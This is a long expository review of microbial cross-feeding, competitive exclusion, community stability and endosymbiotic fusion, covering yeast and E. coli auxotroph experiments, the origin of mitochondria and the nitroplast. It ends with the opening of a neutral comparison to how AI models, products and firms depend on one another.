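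In *A shared limiting resource leads to competitive exclusion in a cross-feeding system*, Hammarlund, Chacón and Harcombe (2019) tested an idea they named "feed the faster grower": if the faster-growing of two cross-feeding species no longer needs the other, the slower one will be lost. They introduced each of two cross-feeding bacteria from rarity, and also used models of the bacteria's metabolism and standard ecological models. The species that remained dependent disappeared only if it grew more slowly than the freed species and the same nutrient limited the total growth of both.

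Suppose first that different nutrients limit the two species. The freed species grows until its own limiting nutrient runs out, and as it grows it releases what the dependent species needs. The dependent species lives on that and on a nutrient that the freed species doesn't use up. The dependent species benefits, and the freed species is unaffected.

If the same nutrient limits both species, the relationship becomes parasitic, because each cell of the dependent species uses some of the nutrient that the freed species could have used. If the dependent species grows 10 percent more slowly and researchers dilute the culture a hundredfold every day, its ratio to the freed species falls by about 37 percent a day. Starting from equal numbers, it would make up about one cell in a million after 30 days. If the dependent species grows faster instead, it spreads until it runs short of what the freed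 species supplies, and both persist.

A beneficiary that shares its helper's limiting nutrient therefore survives only if it has an advantage when well fed. Dependence alone does not provide this advantage. In the Black Queen hypothesis, the advantage comes from the resources the beneficiary saves by losing a function.

Competitors that depend on the same partner can coexist more easily than their competitive abilities suggest. Hammarlund, Gedeon and colleagues (2021), in *Limitation by a shared mutualist promotes coexistence of multiple competing partners*, grew several strains of *E. coli* that competed for one carbon source and exchanged resources with the same strain of *Salmonella*. The *E. coli* strains differed in competitive ability, yet they readily coexisted when the *Salmonella* was present. This may be because what the *Salmonella* supplies can run short as well as the carbon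 source, so the strains can have two limiting resources instead of one, which raises the limit on how many can coexist.

### Supplying the exchanged product, or the food it comes from

Changing the nutrient supply can take one pair through nearly all of these relationships. In *Resource Availability Modulates the Cooperative and Competitive Nature of a Microbial Cross-Feeding Mutualism*, Hoek, Axelrod and colleagues (2016) studied two engineered strains of baker's yeast. One overproduced the amino acid leucine but could not make the amino acid tryptophan, and the other did the reverse. The strains were otherwise almost identical, so they competed for everything else they needed.

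Each day the team moved a tenth of every culture to fresh medium, so a population had to divide about 3.3 times a day to survive. They added tryptophan and leucine in a ratio of 1 to 8, roughly the ratio inside a cell, and varied only the amounts between cultures.

| Tryptophan and leucine added (micromolar) | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | Both strains die out |
| 1 and 8 | Neither strain survives alone, but they survive together |
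| 8 and 64 | Each strain survives alone, and both do better together |
| 32 and 256 | Both persist, but the tryptophan-needing strain reaches lower numbers than it does alone |
| 200 and 1,600 | The tryptophan-needing strain displaces the other |

At the highest concentrations, the leucine-needing strain was about 7.5 percent less fit than its partner. At that rate the ratio between the strains shifts by only about 19 percent a day, so seven days of growth could show a trend towards exclusion but not complete exclusion. The team estimated the end point from the strains' growth rates.

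Hoek and colleagues explained the sequence with a simple model. Let X be the density of the faster strain, which needs tryptophan, and Y the density of the slower strain, which needs leucine. Let a be the amount of amino acid in the medium. Both strains slow down equally as the vessel fills up. Apart from that, the faster strain grows in proportion to

(Y + a) / (Y + a + 0.12)

and the slower one in proportion to

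0.925 × (2X + a) / (2X + a + 0.12)

The factor 0.925 is the slower strain's handicap. The factor 2 means that the faster strain is the more generous supplier.

When a few cells of the slower strain arrive where the faster one is established, Y is close to zero, so the faster strain has only what is in the medium, while the newcomers also have what the residents release. With a at 0.3, the model gives X = 0.3. The residents grow at 71 percent of their maximum rate and the newcomers at 82 percent of the residents' maximum, so the newcomers spread. With a at 0.9, X is about 0.43. The residents then grow at 88 percent of their maximum and the newcomers at 87 percent of it, so the newcomers die out. The residents release as much per cell as before, but the medium already feeds the newcomers so well that the extra hardly helps them.

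Extra nutrients can also make coexistence possible. *Stability of Cross-Feeding Polymorphisms in Microbial Communities* modelled the *E. coli* strains that eat glucose and acetate, using measurements from those strains. When glucose was scarce, the glucose specialist displaced the acetate specialist. At intermediate levels, either strain could displace the other, depending on their starting numbers. The strains could coexist only when glucose was plentiful, and even then one could exclude the other, depending on their starting numbers.

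The two results differ because the experimenters and modellers supplied different things. The yeast received the products they would otherwise have obtained from each other, which made the exchange unnecessary. The *E. coli* received glucose, from which they produce acetate as a by-product, so more glucose means more acetate. A richer environment therefore preserves coexistence only if it increases the exchange instead of replacing it.

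### Extinction after 10,000 generations of coexistence

Competitors can also coexist without needing each other. *Complex Ecotype Dynamics Evolve in Response to Fluctuating Resources* describes two types of bacteria that evolved in one population and could each live alone. Each did better when rare, which is enough for coexistence.

One of Lenski's twelve *E. coli* populations contained a similar pair for more than 10,000 generations. *E. coli* normally cannot grow on citrate when oxygen is present, and Lenski's medium contains about 13 times as much citrate as glucose by weight. After more than 30,000 generations, a lineage in this population evolved the ability to use the citrate. Its cells import citrate by exporting succinate, malate and fumarate, which other cells can eat. The lineage that could not use citrate continued to live on glucose and evolved to grow better on these by-products.

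Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015), in *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*, found that the lineage that could not eat citrate went extinct between generations 43,500 and 44,000. Until then it had made up at least 1 percent of the population. Turner and colleagues suspected that the citrate eaters had evolved a way to exclude it, perhaps by releasing less food or by competing better for glucose.

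If so, the responsible mutants should already have been common in the sample frozen at generation 43,500, because useful mutations in this experiment take hundreds of generations or more to spread. Turner and colleagues therefore thawed that sample and let 20 copies of the population evolve for 500 generations, then did the same with 20 copies from generation 40,000. The lineage survived in all 40, and in a further population that they continued for 2,500 generations.

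They also reintroduced the lost lineage to citrate eaters from before and after the extinction. Starting at about 3,000 cells per millilitre, or 0.001 percent of the population, it increased about a thousandfold in a week, to roughly 4 million. When it started at 30 million, it fell to the same level. The lineage therefore showed negative frequency dependence, increasing when rare and declining when common, even with citrate eaters from after its extinction.

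Random losses during the daily transfers can't explain the extinction either. Each transfer moves one cell in a hundred, and with more than ten million cells of the lost type, the chance of transferring none was less than 1 in 10^43,648. Turner and colleagues concluded that an accident they could not identify had probably killed these cells, such as soap residue in a flask or a fault in the water used to make the medium. The replays and the reintroduction are still strong evidence against competitive exclusion, since an excluded type should not be able to return.

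At generation 50,000, the reintroduced lineage could still invade but reached only about 300,000 cells per millilitre. Some citrate eaters had apparently begun to use the food it had left behind, so it may eventually be unable to invade.

### When a generalist competes with the partners

A generalist performs every function that two mutually dependent partners divide between them, so it can starve both without harming itself. The partners survive competition with it only if the advantage they gain from specialising offsets what they lose by relying on each other.

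A specialist makes one substance instead of two, but it must also make enough for its partner, which reduces its advantage over a generalist. Suppose a cell needs one unit each of two substances per division. Making a unit uses 2 percent of the cell's resources, and maintaining the enzymes for each substance uses 3 percent, however much the cell makes. A generalist uses 10 percent of its resources on the two substances. A specialist that makes one unit for itself and one for its partner uses 7 percent, provided that all of the second unit reaches the partner.

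If only half of what it releases reaches the partner, the specialist must release two units and spends 9 percent. If two fifths arrive, it spends 10 percent, the same as the generalist. If one fifth arrives, it spends 15 percent and loses. In general, specialising pays when

F > c × (1/e − 1)

where F is the fixed expense of maintaining a pathway, c is the expense per unit, and e is the fraction that reaches the partner.

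According to the formula, the specialists could at best match the generalist if there were no fixed expense. Luo and colleagues call this source of savings economies of scale, because the fixed expense of a pathway is spread over more product. They add a second source, comparative advantage. If two strains differ in how efficiently they make each substance, both can gain when each concentrates on what it makes relatively well.

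Small molecules move quickly (glucose typically spreads about 60 micrometres through water in one second), but nearby cells take them up before they go far. *Spatial structure* (Bäcker, Doekes and colleagues, 2026) reports that this uptake can limit an exchange to a few cell lengths, and that in soil the range is about 20 micrometres. When partners are farther apart than that, other cells take up most of what they release.

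A pair that grows faster than a generalist when crowded may fail when sparse, because each cell must wait for its partner's product to build up. In Hoek and colleagues' experiment, pairs at the lowest concentrations that could support them died out if they started with too few cells or with very unequal numbers. A single generalist cell can found a population because it needs no partner.

A generalist that arrives first has a large advantage. A few specialists scattered among established generalists will probably fail, even if the same specialists, once established, would resist a few generalists. But if the generalists leak enough of what the specialists need, each specialist can spread separately as a beneficiary, and the two can come to rely on each other later.

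Zomorrodi and Segrè compared these possibilities for *E. coli* in *Genome-driven evolutionary game theory helps understand the rise of metabolic interdependencies in microbial communities* (2017). For 189 pairs of amino acids, they considered a generalist that makes both, two specialists that each make one, and a strain that makes neither. They estimated how fast each type would grow beside each of the others, at different levels of leakage, with a computer model of the cell's entire metabolism. Then they looked for Nash equilibria, here meaning pairings in which neither type would grow faster if it alone changed into another type.

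In 139 of the 189 cases, there was a range of leakage with two equilibria, one in which the two specialists fed each other and one in which a generalist fed the strain that made neither amino acid. Starting conditions could therefore decide which equilibrium a community reaches. For several amino acid pairs, the generalist lost too much of both products to grow at higher leakage, leaving the two specialists as the only workable pairing. Zomorrodi and Segrè expect that natural leakage seldom reaches such levels, which is consistent with the low leakage that Ramesh's team measured in *E. coli*.

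Hoek and colleagues added two strains to their yeast model: a generalist that makes both amino acids, which they assumed grows more slowly than the specialists, and a strain that makes neither, which they assumed grows faster. The generalist took over when the medium contained little amino acid, and the strain that makes neither took over when it contained a lot. The two specialists resisted both strains only at intermediate concentrations. The team did not test this prediction with real yeast.

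Experiments have produced both outcomes. *Beyond 16S rRNA Community Profiling* cites one in which researchers deleted complementary amino-acid genes from two strains of *E. coli*, and the strains' fitness rose when they grew together. In the naphthalene experiment, the self-sufficient strain won. The formula allows for both outcomes because savings and losses vary between exchanges, but researchers would have to measure F, c and e to test whether it explains these results.

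The losses include the resources that cells use to move substances across their membranes. *Cross-feeding is not necessarily evolutionarily stable*, a conference abstract, describes a simple chemostat model that includes transport and in which cells must divide a limited supply of enzymes among several tasks. Cross-feeding was not evolutionarily stable in that model, even though the exchange seemed to benefit both species.

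### How partnerships collapse

The benefit that keeps a partnership together can also attract strains that contribute nothing. Yeast, for example, cannot absorb sucrose directly, so it releases an enzyme that splits the sugar into glucose and fructose outside the cell, and most of these simpler sugars drift away to other cells. *Bottom-Up Approaches to Synthetic Cooperation in Microbial Communities* describes an experiment in which researchers mixed yeast that produced the enzyme with a mutant that lacked the gene for it. The producers survived because they had preferential access to the sugar they released.

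Zomorrodi and Segrè reproduced this result and found three outcomes. If making the enzyme took few resources and producers captured much of the sugar, the producers took over. If it took many resources or producers captured little of the sugar, the non-producers took over and the population collapsed. Between these extremes, both types coexisted. Adding glucose, which let the non-producers live without the producers, reduced the producers' share and eventually eliminated them. In the *E. coli* model, non-producers of each amino acid likewise took over when its leakage exceeded a certain level. A beneficiary can therefore exclude its helper if the helper keeps too little for itself.

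Theorists disagree about how serious a threat non-producers are. Estrela and Gudelj (2010), in *Evolution of Cooperative Cross-Feeding*, re-examined an earlier model that had made cooperative cross-feeding look fragile. They found that cross-feeding could persist under a wider range of conditions, and that a small number of non-producers did not necessarily destroy a large population. Finn, App and colleagues (2022), in *Reconciling concepts of black queen and tragedy of the commons*, point out that most such analyses cover pairs. In a community with many species, several kinds of non-producer could draw on the same product until it becomes too scarce for everyone.

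Partners can also stop growing without any intruder. In *Low initial metabolite production enhances stability in syntrophic bacterial consortia*, Ye, Dunn and colleagues (2026) paired *E. coli* that could not make lysine with *E. coli* that could not make arginine. They started ten cultures in the same way and moved each to fresh medium every three days. After 27 days, seven had stopped growing and three were still healthy.

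In the failing cultures, the strain that needed lysine usually became dominant, and both strains released less at each transfer. Neither strain could exclude the other permanently, but one could become so common that too few partners were left to feed it. The strains also needed close contact. They exchanged much less when separated by a filter that let small molecules through, and liquid from one strain's culture could not support the other.

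The three surviving cultures had started with lysine-needing cells that released less than those in the failing cultures. Because three survivors were too few to rule out coincidence, the team measured release in 100 isolates of each strain, found wide variation, and started new pairs from low and high producers. The low-producing pairs recovered reliably after dilution and better resisted mutants that released nothing.

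This was surprising, because engineers often make partners overproduce to stabilise them, as in Hoek's yeast. Ye and colleagues found that extra production helped the pair grow only up to a point. Beyond that, more of the product remained in the liquid, where non-producers could use it. A partnership needs enough exchange to grow between dilutions, but a large surplus mainly helps intruders. The team found no consistent differences in the protein-coding parts of the genomes, so they don't yet know why some cells release more than others.

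A community recovers from the loss of a partner more easily if the survivors can live without it. The S clones from Lenski's experiment could evolve into two types again because they did not need the missing L cells. According to a summary on the experiment's website (LTEE), gene activity differed less between the new types than between the original ones, so the replacements filled the vacant role somewhat differently. But if either of Ye's strains disappears, the other starves, leaving no cells from which a replacement could evolve.

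### Does mutual help make large communities less stable?

Ecologists have often credited mutualism with keeping communities stable. Hoek and colleagues note that Coyte, Schluter and Foster questioned this in *The ecology of the microbiome* (2015). One reason for doubt is positive feedback. If two species feed each other, a fall in one reduces the other, which further reduces the first. Competition, by contrast, tends to correct a disturbance, because a species that becomes too common runs out of food.

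The dispute builds on a 1972 result by the ecologist Robert May, who showed that large communities with random interactions become less stable as they gain species and as those species interact more. Real communities can be very diverse, so something about them must differ from the random case.

Clegg and Gross (2026), in *Generalized modeling reveals stabilizing mechanisms in cross-feeding microbial communities*, looked for what might stabilize these communities. Most consumer-resource models specify exactly how growth depends on food. Clegg and Gross instead assumed that a community had reached a steady state, and varied how steeply each rate responds to small changes around that state. They then calculated whether a small disturbance would die away or grow.

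One study generated 450,000 communities, each with 20 to 200 species and 20 to 200 kinds of resource. No community with more species than resources was stable. Among the others, stability was more common when there were many resources per species. The familiar rule that coexisting species cannot outnumber resources therefore still applies when cross-feeding creates the resources.

They then studied 100,000 communities of 75 species and 100 resources to see what made some stable. Communities were more often stable when death rates rose steeply with a species' numbers, when resources drained away faster as they accumulated, and when species switched to whichever food was most abundant. They were less often stable when cells leaked a larger share of their food.

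Leakage was most harmful when the leaked share rose with uptake. Suppose cells eat 100 units of food and leak half. If they eat 110 units and still leak half, they release 55, or 10 percent more. If the leaked share also rises to 60 percent, they release 66, or 32 percent more. If other species turn the by-products back into food for the same cells, this extra release leads to still more uptake and leakage. The effect was much weaker when Clegg and Gross arranged species in a chain, so that by-products passed from one level to the next and never returned.

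Their explanation partly reconciles the two views of mutualism. Cross-feeding allows more species to coexist because it adds resources, but it does not stabilize their populations, and loops of exchange can destabilize them. They suggest that some communities that recycle most of their food persist because their members live in separate compartments or depend on one another for essential substances.

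A model in which all foods are interchangeable cannot test the idea about essential substances, because no species in it needs a particular neighbour. Hoek and colleagues' experiments with yeast give some evidence about partners that do need each other. At the lowest workable nutrient concentrations, the ratio between the two strains quickly settled at about one to one, whatever it had been at the start. The total population took much longer to settle, and some cultures died out before it did. At high concentrations, the total settled quickly, but the ratio was still drifting after five days. Mutual dependence kept the strains' proportions steady but made the pair more likely to die out.

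## When do organisms that need one another fuse into one?

Two organisms fuse into one when neither leaves descendants except together with the other. Dependence helps bring this about but is not enough. Hoek's two yeast strains could not live without each other when nutrients were scarce, yet each cell still divided by itself, and its daughters got nutrients from whatever partners were nearby. Microbes that need one another are common, but *Living together*, a review of microbes that live inside single-celled hosts, counts only four cases in which a bacterium has become a permanent part of another organism's cells.

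### When is a pair one organism?

Biologists call something an evolutionary individual if natural selection can act on it as a unit. This requires a population of units that differ from one another, reproduce, and have offspring that resemble them. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* adds that an individual's parts depend on one another, work together towards reproduction, and have little conflict among themselves.

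In a major transition in individuality, units that once reproduced alone come to reproduce only as part of a whole. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes the parts as sharing a reproductive fate. A liver cell's distant ancestors, for example, lived alone. The liver cell can still divide, but its line ends when the body dies, and only eggs and sperm pass on its genes.

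By this standard, two auxotrophs that feed each other are not an individual, however well they grow. The pair does not produce daughter pairs, because the cells' offspring scatter and mix with those of other cells.

In 2000 the biologist David Queller divided the major transitions into two kinds. Fraternal transitions join relatives, as when single cells formed multicellular bodies or insects formed colonies with sterile workers. Egalitarian transitions join unrelated partners. According to *Evolutionary Connectionism*, relatives gain mainly from economies of scale, while unrelated partners gain from doing different things.

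Relatives and unrelated partners also face different obstacles to fusing into one organism. The cells of a body usually descend from one fertilized egg, so a liver cell that leaves no descendants still helps copies of its own genes to reproduce. By Hamilton's rule, selection can favour that sacrifice. Unrelated partners carry different genes, so neither gains when the other reproduces unless their reproduction is linked. Rainey concludes that an egalitarian transition requires the partners to align their reproductive interests and to be inherited together.

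Cross-feeders that lack different genes face the egalitarian problem even if they are close relatives. Cells in a body specialize by switching genes on and off, so a single egg can give rise to every type. Two *E. coli* auxotrophs that have lost different genes may be otherwise nearly identical, but both must reach a new place to start the partnership there.

### The mitochondrion

The best-known egalitarian transition produced the eukaryotic cell, the kind with a nucleus that makes up animals, plants, fungi and many single-celled organisms. Nearly all eukaryotes have mitochondria, compartments that burn food with oxygen to make ATP, the molecule that powers most work in a cell. Mitochondria descend from a bacterium that entered another cell more than 1.5 billion years ago. Most still contain some DNA, which places their ancestor in or near the bacterial group Alphaproteobacteria. The host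 was either an archaeon (a single-celled organism that resembles a bacterium but belongs to a separate branch of life) or a descendant of one that had already evolved some eukaryotic features.

Several hypotheses about such fusions begin with cross-feeding. In the hydrogen hypothesis, which William Martin and Miklós Müller proposed in 1998, the host was an archaeon that lived on hydrogen and carbon dioxide. Its partner was a bacterium that released both gases as waste when there was no oxygen. Archaea that pressed closer to the bacterium captured more gas, and eventually one surrounded it. The bacterium could then no longer reach food outside, so the host had to bring food in. The host became able to do this after some of the bacterium's genes for taking up and breaking down sugar moved into its DNA. From then on the host could live on sugar and no longer needed hydrogen from outside.

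The hydrogen hypothesis predicts that every eukaryote that has ever lived descends from ancestors with mitochondria. So far this has held up, because the supposed exceptions turned out to have reduced mitochondria or to have lost them. Some of these reduced mitochondria, called hydrogenosomes, release hydrogen, and methane-producing archaea gather around them inside living cells. In 2015 researchers described archaea that were closer relatives of eukaryotes than any previously known. These archaea did not seem to make methane, which seemed to count against the hypothesis, but researchers who later studied their genes concluded that they do depend on hydrogen.

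Other accounts that begin with an exchange between partners differ on which one fed the other. In the reverse flow model of 2019, the host released hydrogen or a similar product and the bacterium consumed it. In the syntrophy hypothesis, published the same year as Martin and Müller's, a methane-producing archaeon first joined a different kind of bacterium, and the ancestor of mitochondria arrived separately.

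The main rival view is that engulfment came first. Many eukaryotes eat by phagocytosis, in which a cell wraps its membrane around prey and digests it inside. If the host already fed this way, some bacteria may have survived undigested and become useful only later. Zachar and Boza (2020), in *Endosymbiosis before eukaryotes*, a review of these hypotheses, favour either this explanation or invasion by a parasite. Their most persuasive point is that cross-feeding explains why two cells would stay close, but not how one gets inside the other. They know of only two ways for one cell to enter another, predation and parasitism, and neither begins with mutual benefit. Defenders of exchange suggest that folds or protrusions of the host's membrane trapped the partner, but Zachar and Boza reply that a cell trapped this way is still outside the host.

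The benefit a fused partner provides today may not be the reason the partnership began. Mitochondria supply ATP to the rest of the cell through a membrane protein that exchanges it for ADP, the spent form of the molecule. This protein probably evolved in the host's lineage after the bacterium that became the mitochondrion had moved in, so the supply of ATP is unlikely to have been what first favored the partnership.

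They also make a weaker argument from missing cases. Cross-feeding is extremely common among bacteria and archaea, yet none of these partnerships seems close to fusion. That counts against cross-feeding as an easy route, but nobody has found a bacterium living inside an archaeon by any route, or a bacterium that preys on archaea. Phagocytosis occurs only in eukaryotes, so the engulfment view requires a host that had already evolved much of the eukaryotic cell without mitochondria, and no such organism survives. Zachar and Boza acknowledge that there is no direct evidence for any of the scenarios. All living eukaryotes descend from an ancestor that already had both a nucleus and mitochondria, which hides the order in which the two appeared.

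Zachar and Boza cite laboratory hosts that came to depend on bacteria that had infected them several years earlier. In another experiment, researchers put *E. coli* that could not make the vitamin thiamine into yeast that could not respire. The bacteria carried a protein for exporting ATP, which they supplied to the yeast in return for thiamine. Exchange can therefore sustain such a partnership, at least once researchers have put the bacteria inside the host.

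### A bacterium that became part of an alga

A much younger case is easier to study because the partners' relatives are still alive. In 1998 the oceanographer Jonathan Zehr found a fragment of DNA from an unknown nitrogen-fixing cyanobacterium in Pacific seawater. The cyanobacterium, later named UCYN-A, turned out to live inside a single-celled marine alga, *Braarudosphaera bigelowii*. UCYN-A gives the alga nitrogen and receives carbon compounds that the alga makes by photosynthesis.

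Coale, Loconte and colleagues (2024), in *Nitrogen-fixing organelle in a marine alga*, argued that UCYN-A is now an organelle, a working part of the cell like a mitochondrion, and named it the nitroplast. Their X-ray images of cells at different stages showed that UCYN-A divides in step with the alga's other organelles. They also identified the proteins inside it. According to the Advanced Light Source, the laboratory where they made the images, the alga makes about half of the proteins UCYN-A needs. Many of these have an extra stretch at one end that seems to direct them to UCYN-A.

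Protein import separates an organelle from a bacterium that merely lives inside a host. Sørensen, Stiller and colleagues (2024), in *Protein import into bacterial endosymbionts and evolving organelles*, point out that a bacterium that needs only small molecules from its host should, in theory, survive outside if someone supplied them, like an auxotroph on a rich medium. Small molecules alone would not sustain a bacterium that has lost essential genes and needs finished proteins from its host.

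Sørensen and colleagues compare bacteria at different stages of integration.

| Bacterium and host | Time together (million years) | Genome (million DNA letters) | Host-made proteins found in or on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photosynthetic organelle of the amoeba *Paulinella* | 90–140 | about 1 | hundreds |
| Nitroplast of the alga *B. bigelowii* | about 91 | about 1.4 | more than 350 |
| Nitrogen fixer in the diatom *Epithemia* | 12–35 | 2.5–3.0 | 6 |
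| Vitamin supplier in *Angomonas*, a single-celled gut dweller of insects | 40–120 | 0.8 | 7 |
| *Buchnera*, amino-acid supplier in the pea aphid | more than 100 | 0.64 | 1 |

Researchers surely missed some proteins, since they detected fewer than 2,000 of the about 35,000 predicted in the aphid. Even so, the differences are large. *Buchnera* has the smallest genome in the table and has lived in aphids for as long as the nitroplast has lived in its alga, but it shows little sign of importing proteins on a large scale. Long association and heavy gene loss therefore do not always turn a resident bacterium into an organelle.

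*Living together* counts the nitroplast as the fourth organelle to evolve from a bacterium, after mitochondria, the chloroplasts of plants and algae, and the photosynthetic organelle of *Paulinella*. The evidence comes from one of up to eight proposed lineages of UCYN-A (*Metagenomics reveals the genetic diversity between sublineages of UCYN-A*), so the others may be less integrated. Even after some 90 million years together, the alga can lose its nitroplast in culture if researchers supply nitrogen compounds, much as Hoek's yeast can do without its partner when given the product they exchange. But nobody has grown the nitroplast without the alga.

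The nitroplast also does not show that cross-feeding comes before engulfment. Its host was already a eukaryote, and a membrane made by the host surrounds the bacterium, as one would expect if the alga had swallowed it.

### What fusion needs besides dependence

These cases suggest that for two organisms to fuse into one, they must pass to the next generation together and reproduce at matching rates, one must usually enclose the other, something must limit conflict between them, and the host must take over essential functions of its guest.

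Joint inheritance, called vertical transmission when a host passes symbionts (organisms living in or on it) to its offspring, lets selection favor helping a partner. Suppose a bacterium inside an alga gives away more nitrogen, and the alga leaves 10 percent more daughters as a result. If each daughter inherits the bacterium's offspring, the bacterium also leaves 10 percent more descendants, so selection favors giving more nitrogen even if the bacterium grows slightly more slowly. If its offspring instead leave and enter whatever algae they meet, the additional algae are equally available to bacteria that give away less nitrogen, so giving more brings no advantage.

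Strict vertical transmission, in which a symbiont passes only from parent to offspring, is uncommon. *The evolution of transmission mode* cites a survey of 127 bacteria that live with hosts. Of these, 108 spread between hosts or from the environment, 14 passed only from parent to offspring, and 5 did both. Three of the 14 were parasites, so being inherited together does not guarantee that both partners benefit.

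Enclosure keeps the same partners together and reduces how much product drifts away to others, so specialising can be advantageous even when it saves few resources.

When one organism lives inside another, the two must divide at about the same rate. If a host divides once a day and its bacteria take 10 percent longer, each host cell has fewer bacteria than its mother had. Starting from 100 per cell, the average falls to one in about 73 host generations, after which many cells have none. Bacteria that divide 10 percent more often than their host would increase a hundredfold per cell in about 66 generations, and would eventually burst it. Hosts can correct small mismatches by rationing the bacteria's food or digesting the surplus. The alga that hosts the nitroplast carries exactly one, which divides in coordination with the cell.

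Conflict arises because bacteria inside a host compete with one another. A bacterium that kept its ATP could outgrow neighbours that gave theirs away, but the host would do badly if all its bacteria did this. Hosts can limit the competition by passing on only a few bacteria to their offspring, so that the bacteria in each host are close relatives. The model in *Microbial warfare and the evolution of symbiosis* suggests that this benefits the host immediately, because related bacteria waste fewer resources on toxins against each other. It also suggests that selection can then favour bacteria that cooperate more with the host.

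A small population that reproduces without sex accumulates harmful mutations, a process called Muller's ratchet. A host that passes on only a few bacteria therefore reduces conflict but gradually damages the bacteria. The host may then compensate for each lost function and come to depend on an ever weaker partner, which Zachar and Boza, following other biologists, call the "evolutionary rabbit hole". Dependence can deepen in this way without benefiting either side, as in the Gray Queen hypothesis.

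Moving genes into the host's nucleus slows the decay, since the nuclear copies escape the ratchet, and gives the host control over how fast the bacterium grows. But the host must then send the proteins back, and bacteria have no machinery for importing them. Their export systems do not simply run in reverse. Mitochondria, chloroplasts, the *Paulinella* organelle and the nitroplast each seem to have acquired their own import route, which helps explain why so few bacteria have become organelles.

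Fusion depends on the host making proteins the bacterium cannot do without, but the genes for those proteins do not have to come from the bacterium. Sørensen and colleagues report no sign that any nitroplast genes moved to the alga's nucleus. In *Paulinella*, about 60 nuclear genes came from the organelle's ancestor and about 170 from other bacteria, and the host's own genes encode most of the proteins the organelle imports.

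Even after a bacterium has become an organelle and can no longer leave its host, the host's lineage can still lose it. Several lineages of single-celled eukaryotes have lost their chloroplasts, and at least one has lost its mitochondria.

### What predicts dependence between hosts and symbionts?

Fisher, Henry and colleagues (2017), in *The evolution of host-symbiont dependence*, tested part of this account across many species. They collected experiments in which researchers had removed beneficial bacteria from a host and measured the harm to the host, such as reduced growth, survival or number of offspring. The data covered 106 partnerships between 58 kinds of bacteria and 89 hosts, including insects, plants, fungi and worms. Because related species tend to resemble one another, the analysis accounted for relatedness among the hosts and among the bacteria.

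Removing bacteria that hosts had inherited from their parents reduced host fitness by 52 percent on average, compared with 21 percent for bacteria acquired from elsewhere. Removing bacteria that supplied nutrients reduced fitness by 43 percent, compared with 28 percent for bacteria that protected the host from enemies. The greatest loss, 61 percent, came from removing inherited bacteria that supplied nutrients. A host needs nutrients in every generation, but it needs protection only when enemies are present.

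Among the 54 partnerships with a known age, older ones were not more dependent. Hosts also did not depend significantly more on bacteria inside their cells than on bacteria outside them, although the result was close to the usual threshold for significance. Living inside host cells may therefore matter mostly because it helps partners stay together over generations, which some hosts manage in other ways.

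The pattern has clear exceptions. The giant tubeworm *Riftia* cannot live without bacteria that each worm picks up from the sea, while aphids that inherit the bacterium *Regiella* do about as well without it. The estimates are also rough. In Fisher and colleagues' tests, the effect of inheritance was unlikely to be due to chance, but the 95 percent interval for its size includes zero. They caution that the comparison between nutrition and defence may partly reflect how researchers test defensive bacteria, since the result depends on how many enemies are in the experiment.

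The study is correlational, so inheritance may not be the cause of dependence. A host that already needs a bacterium benefits from passing it to its young, so dependence could lead to vertical transmission as well as result from it. The sample consists of bacteria living with much larger hosts, so it provides little evidence about two microbes in open water, where neither is big enough to house the other.

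### Why most cross-feeders stay separate

Cross-feeding microbes usually need a product rather than a particular partner, so an auxotroph does equally well on an amino acid from any neighbour. Several species can probably fill the same role, as Goldford's cultures suggested. Even bacteria that live in specialised host cells can be replaced by a better supplier. About 20 million years ago, cereal weevils replaced a bacterium that their ancestors had carried for tens of millions of years with another. Zachar and Boza argue that if the eukaryotic cell had grown out of a loose consortium with changing members, its genome should contain large contributions from several kinds of bacteria. Only the Alphaproteobacteria made a large contribution, though smaller traces of others leave open the possibility of such a consortium.

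Exchange through a common pool makes it harder for pairs to form. A cell that leaks acetate as waste gains nothing by leaking it to one neighbour rather than another, so selection doesn't favour holding on to any of them. The consumer may gain by staying close, and so could evolve to attach itself to the producer. But if many cells release the same product, the consumer does well enough by drifting among them, and mutants that contribute nothing can use the pool too.

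Most partners also disperse separately. Where cells stay beside the same neighbours for a while, as in the dense, sticky layers called biofilms, selection can favour a helpful trait, as Harcombe's work with *E. coli* showed. But once the layer breaks up, its cells mix with others, and the groups leave no offspring of their own. Biologists distinguish selection on temporary groups, which favours individuals that do well alongside others, from selection on groups that themselves reproduce. Only groups that reproduce can become evolutionary individuals. Scarinci's bacteria and yeast did not form such groups even when they stuck together, because the team transferred a mixed sample of the whole culture each time and any cell could end up next to any other.

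Finally, bacteria and archaea have no known way of swallowing a partner. The clearest case of one bacterium living inside another is in mealybugs, where both live within the insect's cells. Zachar and Boza doubt that this is a true analogy because the insect supports both bacteria. Among free-living bacteria, the partners in *Chlorochromatium aggregatum* probably come closest to fusing. A swimming bacterium carries a coat of photosynthetic ones towards the light and receives energy from them. The partners seem to divide in step, so they may be inherited together without either enclosing the other, but how they coordinate their division is unclear.

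Biologists do not yet know whether cross-feeding consortia can become higher-level individuals. Luo and colleagues describe a framework by Salazar and Mitri that scores a group on how much its members help one another, how far they divide up functions, and how entrenched the arrangement is (roughly, how hard it would be to undo). Pairs of auxotrophs score fairly high on help and division of functions but low on entrenchment, consistent with how easily they regain lost abilities or switch to nutrients in the medium. Biologists still dispute whether even lichens, in which a fungus lives with algae or cyanobacteria, are single evolutionary units or close associations of separate ones.

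Luo and colleagues describe ways of making a microbial community more of an individual as unexplored. One could start by growing each founding pair in its own droplet and taking the founders of new droplets only from the droplets that grew best. Pairs would then have offspring, which they lack in a shared flask, and selection could act on each pair as a whole. Biologists could then test whether the partners begin to divide in step, or whether one of them recovers the ability it lost and takes over the droplet.

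## In what sense do AI systems depend on one another?

According to the Black Queen hypothesis, microbes come to depend on one another when they lose burdensome functions whose benefits leak from neighbors that still perform them. Many AI systems also rely on other systems. A chatbot may call a search engine, a code editor may run on a rival company's model, and some developers train their models on the outputs of stronger ones. The comparison with microbes fits parts of these arrangements but fails badly for others.

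### What competes?

A bacterial cell both carries and copies its genes, so biologists can usually say what has lost a function and what is competing. In AI, these roles are split among models, products and firms. A model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a developer sets by training the model on data. A product, such as a chatbot or a code editor, is software that sends requests to one or more models. A firm may train models, sell products or do both.

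AI models do not reproduce. A firm can run as many copies of a model as it has computers for, and it retires the model when it has a better one. Firms and customers select among models and can look ahead, whereas mutations arise whether or not they help. The competitors share two main resources, customers' money and the computing power needed to train and run models.

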